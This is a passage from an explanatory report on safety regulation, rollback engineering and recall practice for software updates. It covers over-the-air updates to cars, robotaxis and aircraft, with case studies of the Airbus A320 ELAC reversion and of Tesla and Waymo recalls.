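- confirmation that it has passed adequate verification and validation

Zastrow (2021) listed these records in a presentation for Stellantis, four years before its subsidiary released the Jeep update. The entry on affected systems should have drawn attention to the hybrid drive.

The regulation also covers updates by cable in a workshop, but it sets extra conditions for those sent over the air. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation and to recover if it fails. The manufacturer must prevent driving during the installation if that would be unsafe. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must either return to its previous software or go into a safe state. The owner must be told beforehand what the update changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it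 succeeded.

None of this requires a manufacturer to release an update to a small group first. A carmaker could keep every record, install the update safely and still send a faulty version to all its customers on the same day. The regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for choosing the tests and showing that they were adequate.

ISO 24089, an international standard published in 2023, covers the engineering work behind an update, including the company's internal processes, the servers that distribute updates, the functions a vehicle needs to install them, the update package and the release campaign. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it as the closest standard to Regulation 156. UL points out that a manufacturer needs these processes in place before a vehicle goes on sale, because it won't have time to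 build them after discovering a dangerous fault.

UN officials are still refining how the rules apply to cars already on the road. Proposed guidance from April 2026 refers manufacturers to ISO 24089 as supporting material, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate proposal from May would let manufacturers apply for approvals that distinguish between software in new cars and software in cars already registered.

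### China's rules on filing updates

China requires carmakers to file their over-the-air updates with the industry ministry and the market regulator. On 25 February 2025, the two agencies issued a joint notice that sorts updates into four classes. The law firm CMS explains these classes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*.

| What the update does | What the carmaker needs |
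|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | A completed filing |
| Changes those parameters | A permit for the change, then a filing |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | A permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Corrects a defect or carries out a recall | Compliance with the recall rules and an immediate stop to making and selling the defective cars |

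The market regulator reviews the filings partly to stop carmakers from using updates to conceal defects. Its August 2025 draft rules went further and would have banned companies from sending out software without thorough testing, according to Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. The February notice contains no penalties, so the agencies must rely on existing rules. Under those rules, a carmaker that fails to file required recall information and ignores an order to correct this can be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large company.

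China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 sets technical requirements for software updates and the systems that manage them. According to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), it took effect in January 2026, but an amendment later that month limited it to passenger and goods vehicle types submitted for approval on or after 1 July 2026. Types approved earlier are exempt for now, but the filing rules still apply to them.

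Carmakers in China must also get the user's confirmation before installing any update, which lets owners refuse unwanted changes but complicates a staged rollout. The carmaker can choose which cars to offer the update to first, but owners who accept quickly may drive differently from those who wait, and cars whose owners never respond will keep the old software.

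## Returning a fleet to earlier software

A rollback works only if each machine can still obtain the old version, accept it as genuine and run it with its present parts and data. A single machine can often roll itself back within minutes of a failed update. Rolling back thousands of machines weeks later is harder, because their parts, settings and stored data have changed since.

### Two copies on one machine

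Many connected machines have two storage areas, called slots, for their main software. The machine runs the version in one slot while the other is idle. A typical update has five steps:

1. The machine downloads the new version into the idle slot and keeps working.
2. It checks the manufacturer's digital signature and the file's *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them.
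3. Once parked, the machine restarts from the new slot on a trial basis.
4. The new software runs health checks, for example on whether every sensor is sending data and whether the brakes respond.
5. If the checks pass, the new slot becomes the normal one. If they fail, the machine restarts from the old slot.

The automatic return cannot depend on the new software, which may have crashed. The boot program, which starts the computer, therefore counts attempts to start the new software and goes back to the old slot after, say, three failures. A separate hardware timer forces a restart if the new software freezes.

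Many of the smaller computers in a vehicle have no room for a second copy of their software. Uptane, an open standard for secure vehicle updates, recommends that such a computer save its working version elsewhere, such as on the vehicle's main update computer, before installing an update. Without that backup, an interrupted installation could leave the computer with no usable software.

Health checks take seconds or minutes, so they mostly catch software that fails immediately. They would not reveal that a car misjudges flooded roads. If such a fault appears later, the operator can still order the car to restart into the old version, which stays in the idle slot until the next update overwrites it. Downloading a 10-gigabyte version instead would take over an hour at 20 megabits per second.

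The idle slot is no help if the fault predates the latest update. Suppose version 5.2 introduced a fault that staff discover only after the cars have installed 5.3. The two slots then hold 5.3 and 5.2, both faulty, and every car has to download 5.1.

### Versions that depend on one another

A driverless car's driving program works with maps, neural networks, calibration data and *firmware*, the software inside parts such as cameras and brake units. Restoring an old version of only the program or one of these other components can create a new fault. For example, calibration data record the position and angle of each camera, so an old program that misreads a newer calibration file may place a pedestrian half a metre from their true position.

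With five components and three versions of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and the manufacturer will have tested only a few of them. It is safer to treat each release as a bundle and restore a complete bundle that has worked before.

In Uptane's deployment guide, a server called the Director keeps an inventory of the software in each vehicle and of which versions need or conflict with one another. A vehicle that has not confirmed its last update may not have installed it. For example, if the Director tells two computers in a car to move from version 1 to version 2 and receives no reply, either computer could still have version 1. If version 1 on one computer conflicts with version 3 on the other, the Director should not send version 3 until the car reports what it has installed.

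A rollback needs the same caution, because a car that lost its connection halfway through could end up with old brake firmware and a new driving program.

#### Stored data and different hardware

An update may also convert a machine's stored data, such as a warehouse robot's floor map, to a format that the old version cannot read. The manufacturer can keep a copy of the old map, but after a rollback the robot would lose every change recorded since the update, including the new position of a shelf that workers had moved.

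Manufacturers can prevent data loss during a rollback by changing the data format over two releases. The first release can read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. A robot can then go back from the second release to the first, which can read the data the second wrote.

Some machines have no earlier software version that supports their hardware. If a carmaker switched to a new camera in June and only software from June onwards supports it, cars with that camera cannot run the May version. The operator might roll back most of the fleet and park or restrict the rest. Testing the rollback on every hardware variant before each release would identify these cars.

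### Why machines reject old software

An old version may contain a security weakness that the manufacturer has since corrected. Its signature is still genuine, so an attacker who could install it would bring the weakness back. Many devices therefore store a counter and reject any software with a lower number. This *anti-rollback protection* also blocks a return to old software when the new software proves unsafe.

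The protection can even prevent a single machine from returning automatically to its earlier software. If the counter goes up as soon as the new version is installed, and that version then fails its health checks, the boot program will reject the old slot. The machine should raise the counter only after the new version has passed the checks.

#### How Uptane and The Update Framework check an update

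Uptane builds on The Update Framework, a general design for secure software updates. Both rely on signed *metadata*, small files that describe the software. The table lists the four kinds of metadata in Uptane.

| Metadata | What it lists | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign each kind of file | Software signed by an outsider |
| Targets | The length and hash of each software file | Altered or substituted software |
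| Snapshot | The current version of each Targets file | A mixture of files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The current version of the Snapshot file | The concealment of a newer release |

The vehicle rejects metadata with a lower version number than the metadata it already has. It also rejects expired metadata, which limits what The Update Framework calls an indefinite freeze attack. In such an attack, someone keeps sending a device files it has already seen, so that it does not learn of new ones. During a safety rollback, the attack could keep cars on the faulty version.

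Attackers can exploit version checks through a *fast-forward attack*, in which they raise the version numbers so high that devices treat every later genuine update as a rollback. To recover, a manufacturer using Uptane replaces the relevant signing keys, and each vehicle deletes its old Snapshot and Timestamp files and starts from the new ones.

Uptane also divides authority between two servers. The Image repository holds the approved software, with metadata signed by keys that the manufacturer keeps offline. The Director is online and chooses what each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main update computer accepts software only if the descriptions from both servers match, so an attacker who controls only the Director cannot introduce unapproved software. Smaller computers in the vehicle may check only the Director's metadata, which gives them less protection.

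An attacker who controls the Director could still choose a genuine but outdated version. To prevent this, the offline keys also sign a *release counter* for each version, and the vehicle rejects any version with a lower counter than the installed one.

#### Allowing a rollback for safety

A manufacturer could permit any rollback by leaving all the counters equal, but Uptane's guide advises against this because an attacker could then restore any old version too. It recommends raising the counter only when an earlier version must not be reinstalled. The table applies this to three invented releases.

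| Version | Main change | Release counter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | New maps | 7 |
| 5.2 | Smoother braking | 7 |
| 5.3 | Correction of a security weakness | 8 |

The Director alone can return a car from 5.2 to 5.1, because the counters are equal. A car with 5.3 will reject 5.2 unless the manufacturer signs new metadata that give 5.2 a counter of at least 8. Signing requires the offline keys, so this rollback is slower, especially if the people who hold them are away. It also brings back the security weakness.

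Alternatively, engineers can build a version 5.4 that combines the driving behaviour of 5.2 with the security fix from 5.3. The cars accept it as an ordinary update. This is usually the best choice if the security weakness is serious, but no car has driven with that combination before, so it needs more testing than a true rollback.

The guide also recommends removing obsolete versions from the signed list so that an attacker has fewer to choose from, but this leaves the manufacturer with fewer versions to roll back to. A reasonable compromise is to keep the last version known to be safe until its successor has covered enough miles to be trusted in its place.

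### Choosing between a rollback and other remedies

Instead of rolling back, the operator can disable one feature, narrow the conditions in which the machines work, or *fix forward*, which means releasing a new, corrected version.

| Remedy | When it works | Usual time | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The old version lacks the fault and still fits the machine | Minutes from an idle slot, otherwise hours or days | Safety fixes made since |
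| Disable a feature | The fault is in something the machine can do without | Minutes or hours, if a setting controls it | Any protection the feature gave |
| Narrow operations | Staff know what triggers the fault | Minutes or hours, if the operator controls the fleet | Service in those conditions |
| Fix forward | Engineers understand the fault | Days to months | Continued exposure to the fault until the release |

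The decision to roll back depends first on whether the old version was free of the fault. Earlier versions of Waymo's software probably had its flood defect too, so a rollback would not have fixed it. If a fault is rare, an old version's clean record is weak evidence that the fault was absent. Comparing the code, or rerunning the incident in simulation with the old version, gives stronger evidence.

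The operator also has to compare how long each remedy takes with the safety fixes that a rollback would remove. Suppose a new fault causes *f* serious events a day across the fleet, while the old version would cause *g* a day because it lacks later fixes. A corrected version will take *T* days and a rollback *t* days. The expected number of serious events until the correction arrives is

Fixing forward only: f × T

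Rolling back first: f × t + g × (T − t)

If a fleet drives 600,000 miles a day and a fault causes one serious event per million miles, f is 0.6 events a day. Waiting ten days for a correction would lead to six expected events. If a rollback takes one day and the old version causes 0.2 events a day (g), the total falls to 0.6 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.4. But if the old version lacks fixes and so causes 0.8 events a day, the total rises to 7.8. However quickly staff can carry it out, a rollback reduces harm only if g is smaller than f.

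Restricting operations can work better than either option. If the operator takes an hour to impose restrictions that keep the cars away from 90% of the situations that trigger the fault, about 0.6 events remain over the ten days. The operator could do this first, then decide whether to roll back once it has more information.

Disabling a feature suits a fault that has long been in the software. In October 2020 Tesla gave some users of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass certain stop signs without fully stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) records that the company met US regulators twice about the function in January 2022 and then decided to disable it. Returning to the software from before October 2020 would also have removed fifteen months of other changes.

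### The Airbus A320 reversion of November 2025

Airliners have pilots, but the A320 case shows what a rollback involves when thousands of machines belong to many owners. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico when its nose suddenly pitched down and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the US investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025).

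The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA. The movement probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

Airbus traced a possible cause to one version of the ELAC software, L104. On 28 November it sent airlines a bulletin, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), which said one type of ELAC running that version was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computers did not have the problem, so airlines were to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

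The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the change mandatory the same day. The FAA (2026) sent its emergency order to all known US owners and operators. EASA allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work.

Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software can protect important values by storing several copies or adding codes that reveal errors. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* guessed that L104 had added a function without protecting the data it needed. That would explain how older software could fix a problem caused by radiation, but Airbus's bulletin does not give this level of detail.

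#### Two or three hours per aircraft, or new computers

Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. The work depended on the equipment.

| Equipment | What technicians did |
|---|---|
| Reloadable computers in an aircraft equipped for loading | Loaded L103+ on both computers, one at a time |
| Reloadable computers in an aircraft not equipped for loading | Replaced both computers |
| Computers that cannot be reloaded on the aircraft | Replaced both computers |

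After each loading, the technicians checked the computer's part number to confirm that it had the right version.

About two-thirds of the affected jets needed only a fairly short software reversion, according to industry sources quoted by Hepher, Lampert and Catchpole (2025) in *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*. American Airlines had about 340 aircraft to change and expected each to take about two hours. The estimated number of jets needing new computers fell over the weekend to below the initial 1,000, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025).

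Technicians loaded the software by cable from a portable device called a data loader. Using a cable protects the aircraft from remote attacks but limits how many aircraft they can change at once. At least one major airline did not have enough loaders. At two hours per aircraft, a fleet of 340 would take 68 hours with ten loaders and 18 hours with forty.

Dawn reported that Airbus also lacked a complete live view of which software version each aircraft was using, and that its first alert did not list serial numbers. A Finnair flight waited on the tarmac while staff checked the plane's version. Over the next 24 hours engineers identified the individual aircraft, and several airlines lowered their estimates of how many were affected.

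By Monday 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus (2025). Some airlines finished over the weekend without cancelling a flight. JetBlue expected to have 137 of its 150 affected aircraft ready by that Monday and planned to cancel about 20 flights that day. Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December.

#### What the older software lacked

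L104 was itself a safety improvement. It delayed stalls by limiting how far pilots could raise the nose after the aircraft had lost its normal flight protections, according to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024). It also kept some protections working after certain double failures. Most aircraft that returned to L103+ presumably lost these functions.

Rolling back was still reasonable because the lost functions mainly help after other equipment has failed, whereas the suspected fault could affect an aircraft in normal flight. The link to the JetBlue incident was unproven, but waiting for proof would have kept thousands of aircraft flying with a possible structural hazard when a tested alternative took a few hours to install.

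The loss has lasted longer than the grounding. In February 2026, Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reported that 20% of the A320 fleet had the nose limit, although the November order had covered about half the fleet. L104 was also no longer listed in the contents of Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026).

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) keeps the ban on reinstalling L104 in aircraft that had to replace it. It allows later approved computers in those aircraft, so airlines no longer have to stay on the older L103+. EASA still described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor in the incident.

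### Tesla's withdrawal of a Full Self-Driving beta in October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent software version 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of drivers testing Full Self-Driving. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking, which could cause a following vehicle to hit the car. Tesla could reach its cars remotely and had a correction ready within two days.

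Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) attributes the fault to two chips that failed to communicate properly when the car woke from a standby mode in which one of them was asleep. The neural networks that processed video then ran less consistently and could give wrong speeds for other vehicles. A health check after an ordinary restart might have missed the fault, because it depended on waking from standby.

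Within hours on Sunday, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it disabled the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. The report does not give how many cars received each remedy, so it is weak evidence for how well the rollback itself worked.

Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and wrote a corrected version, 2021.36.5.3. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and turned the disabled functions back on in cars that had installed it. On Tuesday Tesla decided to declare a recall of 11,728 vehicles. It had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries. By 12 November every car had the corrected version or a later one.

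Disabling emergency braking replaced one risk with another. This was easier to justify because each car had a driver who could brake and the correction followed a day later. A robotaxi with unreliable emergency braking would have to stay parked until it had working software.

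## Vehicle recalls when the remedy is software

Congress wrote the recall law in the 1960s and 1970s for cars with bad parts, which required manufacturers to find the owners and get them to visit a workshop. Companies now often repair a software fault first and file the recall afterwards. Tesla, for example, was already sending out the corrected version of its October 2021 beta software when it decided to declare a recall.

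### What US law requires

A manufacturer must recall a vehicle or equipment that violates a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. No federal standard specifies how an automated driving system must drive, so robotaxi recalls usually concern defects. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if a significant number of units fail in normal use. The court defined "significant" as only more than trivial, and the number of failures required depends partly on how dangerous they are.

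The manufacturer normally decides whether a safety defect exists. If it finds one, it has five working days to report it to NHTSA under 49 CFR Part 573. Part 577 requires it to write to owners, normally within 60 days of the report. If there is no remedy yet, owners get an interim letter and a second one later. The manufacturer must repair or replace the product or refund the price, at no charge unless the vehicle is more than 15 years old.

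NHTSA can investigate on its own initiative or after complaints. If it finds a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, the agency can order a recall after a public meeting, and the company can fight the order in court. Few cases get that far because most manufacturers agree to a recall during the investigation. These recalls, which companies like to call voluntary, are voluntary only in that NHTSA did not order them. A company must report a safety defect once it concludes that its product has one.

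The five working days start when the company makes its decision, so it has some control over the deadline. NHTSA can seek civil penalties from a manufacturer that should have decided sooner, and these can exceed $130 million for a related series of violations.

After a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query* to check whether the remedy was adequate and covered enough vehicles. If not, the agency can demand another recall.

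A recall does not automatically take cars off the road. Owners can generally keep driving, but dealers may not sell a new car with an unrepaired recall defect, and larger rental companies may not rent out a car that has one.

### The flooded-road recall

Waymo's flooded-road recall, number 26E026, went through most of these steps within three weeks. It began on 20 April 2026 in San Antonio, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater and drove into it at reduced speed. The "E" in the number stands for equipment, because Waymo recalled its driving system rather than the cars. The dates below come from Waymo's report to NHTSA and the agency's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

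| Step | General rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The manufacturer concludes that a safety defect exists | Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April |
| Report | Within five working days | 1 May, according to NHTSA |
| Letters to owners | Normally within 60 days of the report | None, because Waymo owned all 3,791 cars |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Limits on weather and roads from 20 April, final remedy in development |
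| Progress reports | Eight quarterly, then three annual | NHTSA asked for the full series |

If the report arrived on 1 May, Waymo met the deadline on its last day. The published version has a submission date of 6 May and is probably a revision.

Waymo defined the recalled product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20". By that definition, a car stopped being defective when Waymo changed where and when it could drive, even if its response to deep water had not changed. NHTSA accepted these limits only as an interim remedy. In a letter of 11 May, it reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe the actual remedy in an amended report.

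The limits were a reasonable first response, since Waymo could apply them within hours. But they depend on predicting where water will collect, and flash floods are hard to predict. Waymo left blank the report's field for the cause of the defect. The car had detected the water, so the fault was probably in how its software responded, but outsiders can't tell whether Waymo needed to change one rule or retrain a large part of the system.

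The headline of Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) made the over-the-air repair sound further along than it was. According to the article, Waymo had only interim limits in place while it finished the full remedy.

Waymo does not appear to have published the amended report by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether its cars can now handle flooded roads or still just avoid them. A Waymo car stopped for water on San Francisco's Oak Street that November, but this doesn't answer the question because Oak Street is a city street and the recall concerned faster roads.

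NHTSA's reply also shows how poorly the procedure fits a company that owns its whole fleet. The agency asked Waymo for a draft of its letter to owners and counted the deadline for the first quarterly report from the quarter in which Waymo notified purchasers, but the vehicles had no purchasers and no owner other than Waymo.

### Why companies recall cars they have already repaired

A manufacturer's duty to report arises from the defect, so the company must still report the defect even if it has repaired every car. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo about its cars passing stopped school buses and asked whether the company had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall.

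Without this rule, a company could fix a dangerous fault overnight and never disclose it. NHTSA would have no formal record of what the company had promised to correct, and would find it harder to notice the same fault at another company. Someone injured before the update might not learn that the manufacturer knew of the defect.

A recall report can appear months after the software has been repaired. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the defect was in software from before a release of 7 November 2024. That release corrected the defect six months before it appeared in the public record.

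Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, follows the same procedure. In May 2025, after a collision in Las Vegas, it recalled 270 vehicles whose software it had already updated. It filed another recall, concerning smoke, in July 2026.

Waymo filed one of its two November 2026 recalls after correcting the software. That recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The other, number 26E086, concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo listed eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways altogether, as it had kept them away from flooded roads.

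The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that these recalls covered 3,871 vehicles rather than 4,488. The lower figure matches Waymo's construction-zone recall in June, so the press report may give the figure for the wrong recall.

### The school-bus recall

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while the signals were still active. In one case described by NHTSA, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off on the right.

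Waymo traced the behaviour to two functions that worked badly together. A long-standing feature was designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to let the bus through.

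This kind of fault is hard to find by testing one change at a time, because the older feature had not caused this behaviour before. The new predictions might also have looked good in a test that measured only their overall accuracy. To catch the fault, a test had to check whether the car stayed stopped for as long as the bus's signals were on.

The table combines dates from Waymo's report to NHTSA with later events.

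| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most cars have the August release |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo committee approves an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update in stages on all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
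| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | New incidents involving school buses in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Since the fault came with a single release, Waymo could in principle have rolled the cars back to the software from before August. It chose to fix the fault in a new release instead, and 18 days passed between the committee's decision and the last update. Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update.

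Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Such a comparison can help a company judge how urgent a problem is, but it is a poor reason to leave a fault uncorrected, because one update can remove a software fault from every car, while no single fix can correct every human driver.

#### The request to stop during school hours

The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually travel to and from school. Waymo declined because it believed its recent software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

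Later events made that confidence look premature. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, is examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and similar ones, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. If Waymo had paused for a few hours on school days, it would have lost some rides but protected children while it checked its repair. Waymo accepted a comparable limit for flooded roads four months later.

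#### What the later violations show

NHTSA will use its query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In early December, the query had been open for only a month and NHTSA had announced no finding. The query could lead to a new or larger recall.

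Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the...* (2026) points out that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, but that this reveals little without the total, which the agency withheld as confidential. The faulty release was on most cars for about nine school weeks, and roughly 35 more passed between the update and the query. If 20 violations had occurred in those nine weeks and 21 in the next 35, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen 73%, from 2.2 to 0.6. If the update had made no difference, about 80% of the violations would have come after it, and more than that if the fleet was growing.

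Even a large fall in violations would not show that the remedy was adequate. Waymo described a specific error in which a car that was stopping for a bus moved off again. If some later violations happened because a car never recognized the bus, or misread its lights, the update may have corrected the reported error without fixing a wider problem. NHTSA therefore needs to know the cause of each incident as well as the number of incidents.

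Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are a weak measure because they require a camera or a police officer to be present. Waymo's own logs should contain every encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars pass illegally less than once in 10,000 encounters, by the same calculation as for the mileage of a staged rollout. If each of 3,000 cars met a stopped school bus once a week, that would take ten school weeks. Waymo could have collected this evidence by the spring of 2026, and publishing it would answer much of the criticism.

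Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist who criticized Waymo after the San Francisco blackout, thinks the company's problems go beyond school buses. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he faults it for repeatedly relying on quick repairs that failed. The record since then gives him some support. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), every driverless car had an update for freeway construction zones by 29 June, but cars were entering closed freeway lanes again in October.

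### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 had a harder aim, which was to change how drivers behaved. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after several Teslas using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

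The recall covered about 2.03 million vehicles, nearly every Tesla in the United States with the steering function. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted the recall. Its over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from the highways it was designed for, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

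In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query on the same vehicles, because updated cars had continued to crash and its first tests had raised concerns. The agency also objected that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

NHTSA counted 20 crashes of updated cars that might be relevant. In a fleet of two million, some crashes would have happened even with an excellent remedy, so the count alone is weak evidence that the remedy failed. A good test would compare crashes per mile driven with the system on, before and after the update, on similar roads, and measure how long drivers looked away. NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in May 2024, and the query was still open in 2025.

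### How many vehicles get the remedy

Over-the-air updates reach more of the recalled cars than repairs that require a dealership visit. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that manufacturers had repaired about 65% of recalled vehicles on average. Some owners never get the recall letter, and others don't think the repair is worth a trip to the dealership. At that rate, a recall the size of Tesla's would leave about 700,000 cars unrepaired.

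Waymo's school-bus update reached every car in 12 days, and Tesla's corrected beta reached all 11,728 cars in under three weeks in 2021. Both cases were favourable because Waymo owns its cars and Tesla's drivers had volunteered to test new software. A carmaker with ordinary customers will probably reach a smaller share of its cars or take longer.

A recall's completion rate shows only what share of vehicles received the remedy. That used to be a fair measure of success because the main difficulty was getting the new part into the car. A new airbag inflator, for example, nearly always fixes the problem with the old one. Software is easy to install but less certain to fix the problem. Waymo's school-bus recall had a completion rate of 100% before the company filed it, and NHTSA is still asking whether the remedy worked.

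NHTSA's progress reports were designed to track installation. They would be more useful for software recalls if companies also had to report how often the dangerous behaviour occurred per mile or per encounter after the update.

### Recalls in Europe, Britain and China

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company can send out a repair without federal approval. In Europe, Britain and China, authorities approve vehicle types before sale, and a repair that changes an approved feature may need approval too.

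| Place | Who starts a recall | Who can order one | Does an update need new approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer | NHTSA | No federal approval |
| European Union | The manufacturer, which informs the approval authority | National authorities, or the European Commission for the whole Union | Yes, if it affects something the approval covers |
| United Kingdom | The manufacturer, working with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency | The authorities, under product safety law | Yes, if it affects something the approval covers |
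| China | The manufacturer | The market regulator | A permit for changes to main technical parameters or autonomous driving functions, otherwise a filing |

Regulatory approval can catch a bad repair before it reaches the road, but it takes time. In October 2015 Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests. Many needed only new software, but the KBA had to approve it for each group of models, which took about a year. That delay was tolerable for a pollution problem, but if a fault could soon kill someone, the manufacturer would have to limit or disable the affected function while it waited for approval.

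Like NHTSA, China's regulator treats a remote update that corrects a safety defect as a recall. In January 2024, a few weeks after the US Autopilot recall, the regulator announced that Tesla would recall about 1.6 million cars in China over drivers' misuse of the same steering function, again by over-the-air update.

Britain is also preparing a separate system for self-driving vehicles under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company will be legally responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and the government will be able to suspend or withdraw the authorization. That could be quicker than a recall, because the government could stop the vehicles from driving themselves before anyone has designed a repair.

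### Whether "recall" is the right word

In 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the word "recall" "anachronistic" for an over-the-air update. Many people take the word to mean that cars go back to the manufacturer. ABC11 corrected an earlier version of *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which said Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 robotaxis off the road. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the school-bus recall had removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road, although they had all received the update weeks before and stayed in service.

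Because of this confusion, owners who get several notices a year about repairs already made may ignore the one that asks them to stop driving. A company that expects alarming headlines after every recall also has a reason to describe a safety correction as a routine improvement.

Defenders of the word "recall" reply that a defect, such as driving past a stopped school bus, is equally dangerous whether the remedy is a new part or new software. The word also has a settled legal meaning. A milder term such as "safety update", which manufacturers have an obvious interest in using, could make a serious defect sound like maintenance.

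Those who defend calling software fixes "recalls" have the stronger case on the law, because the duties to report, to repair for free and to answer for an inadequate remedy matter at least as much for software as for parts. Critics are right, however, that the word misinforms the public. NHTSA could fix most of this without a change in the law by putting three facts at the top of each notice: whether owners need to do anything, how many vehicles already have the remedy, and whether it corrects the fault or only keeps vehicles away from the conditions that trigger it. Readers of the flooded-road recall notice would then have learned that no owner had to act and that all 3,791 cars had new limits but none had a final repair.

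## Recalling industrial machines and consumer robots

NHTSA's recall powers cover only road vehicles and their equipment. For other robots, which authority can order a repair depends mainly on what the robot is used for.

| Use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse | National market surveillance authorities | No agency with a general power to order a recall, though inspectors can act against the employer |
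| Home | National market surveillance authorities | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
| Surgery | National medical-device authorities | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

The manufacturer usually starts the process, and the authority steps in if the manufacturer does too little.

### Machines and consumer products in the European Union

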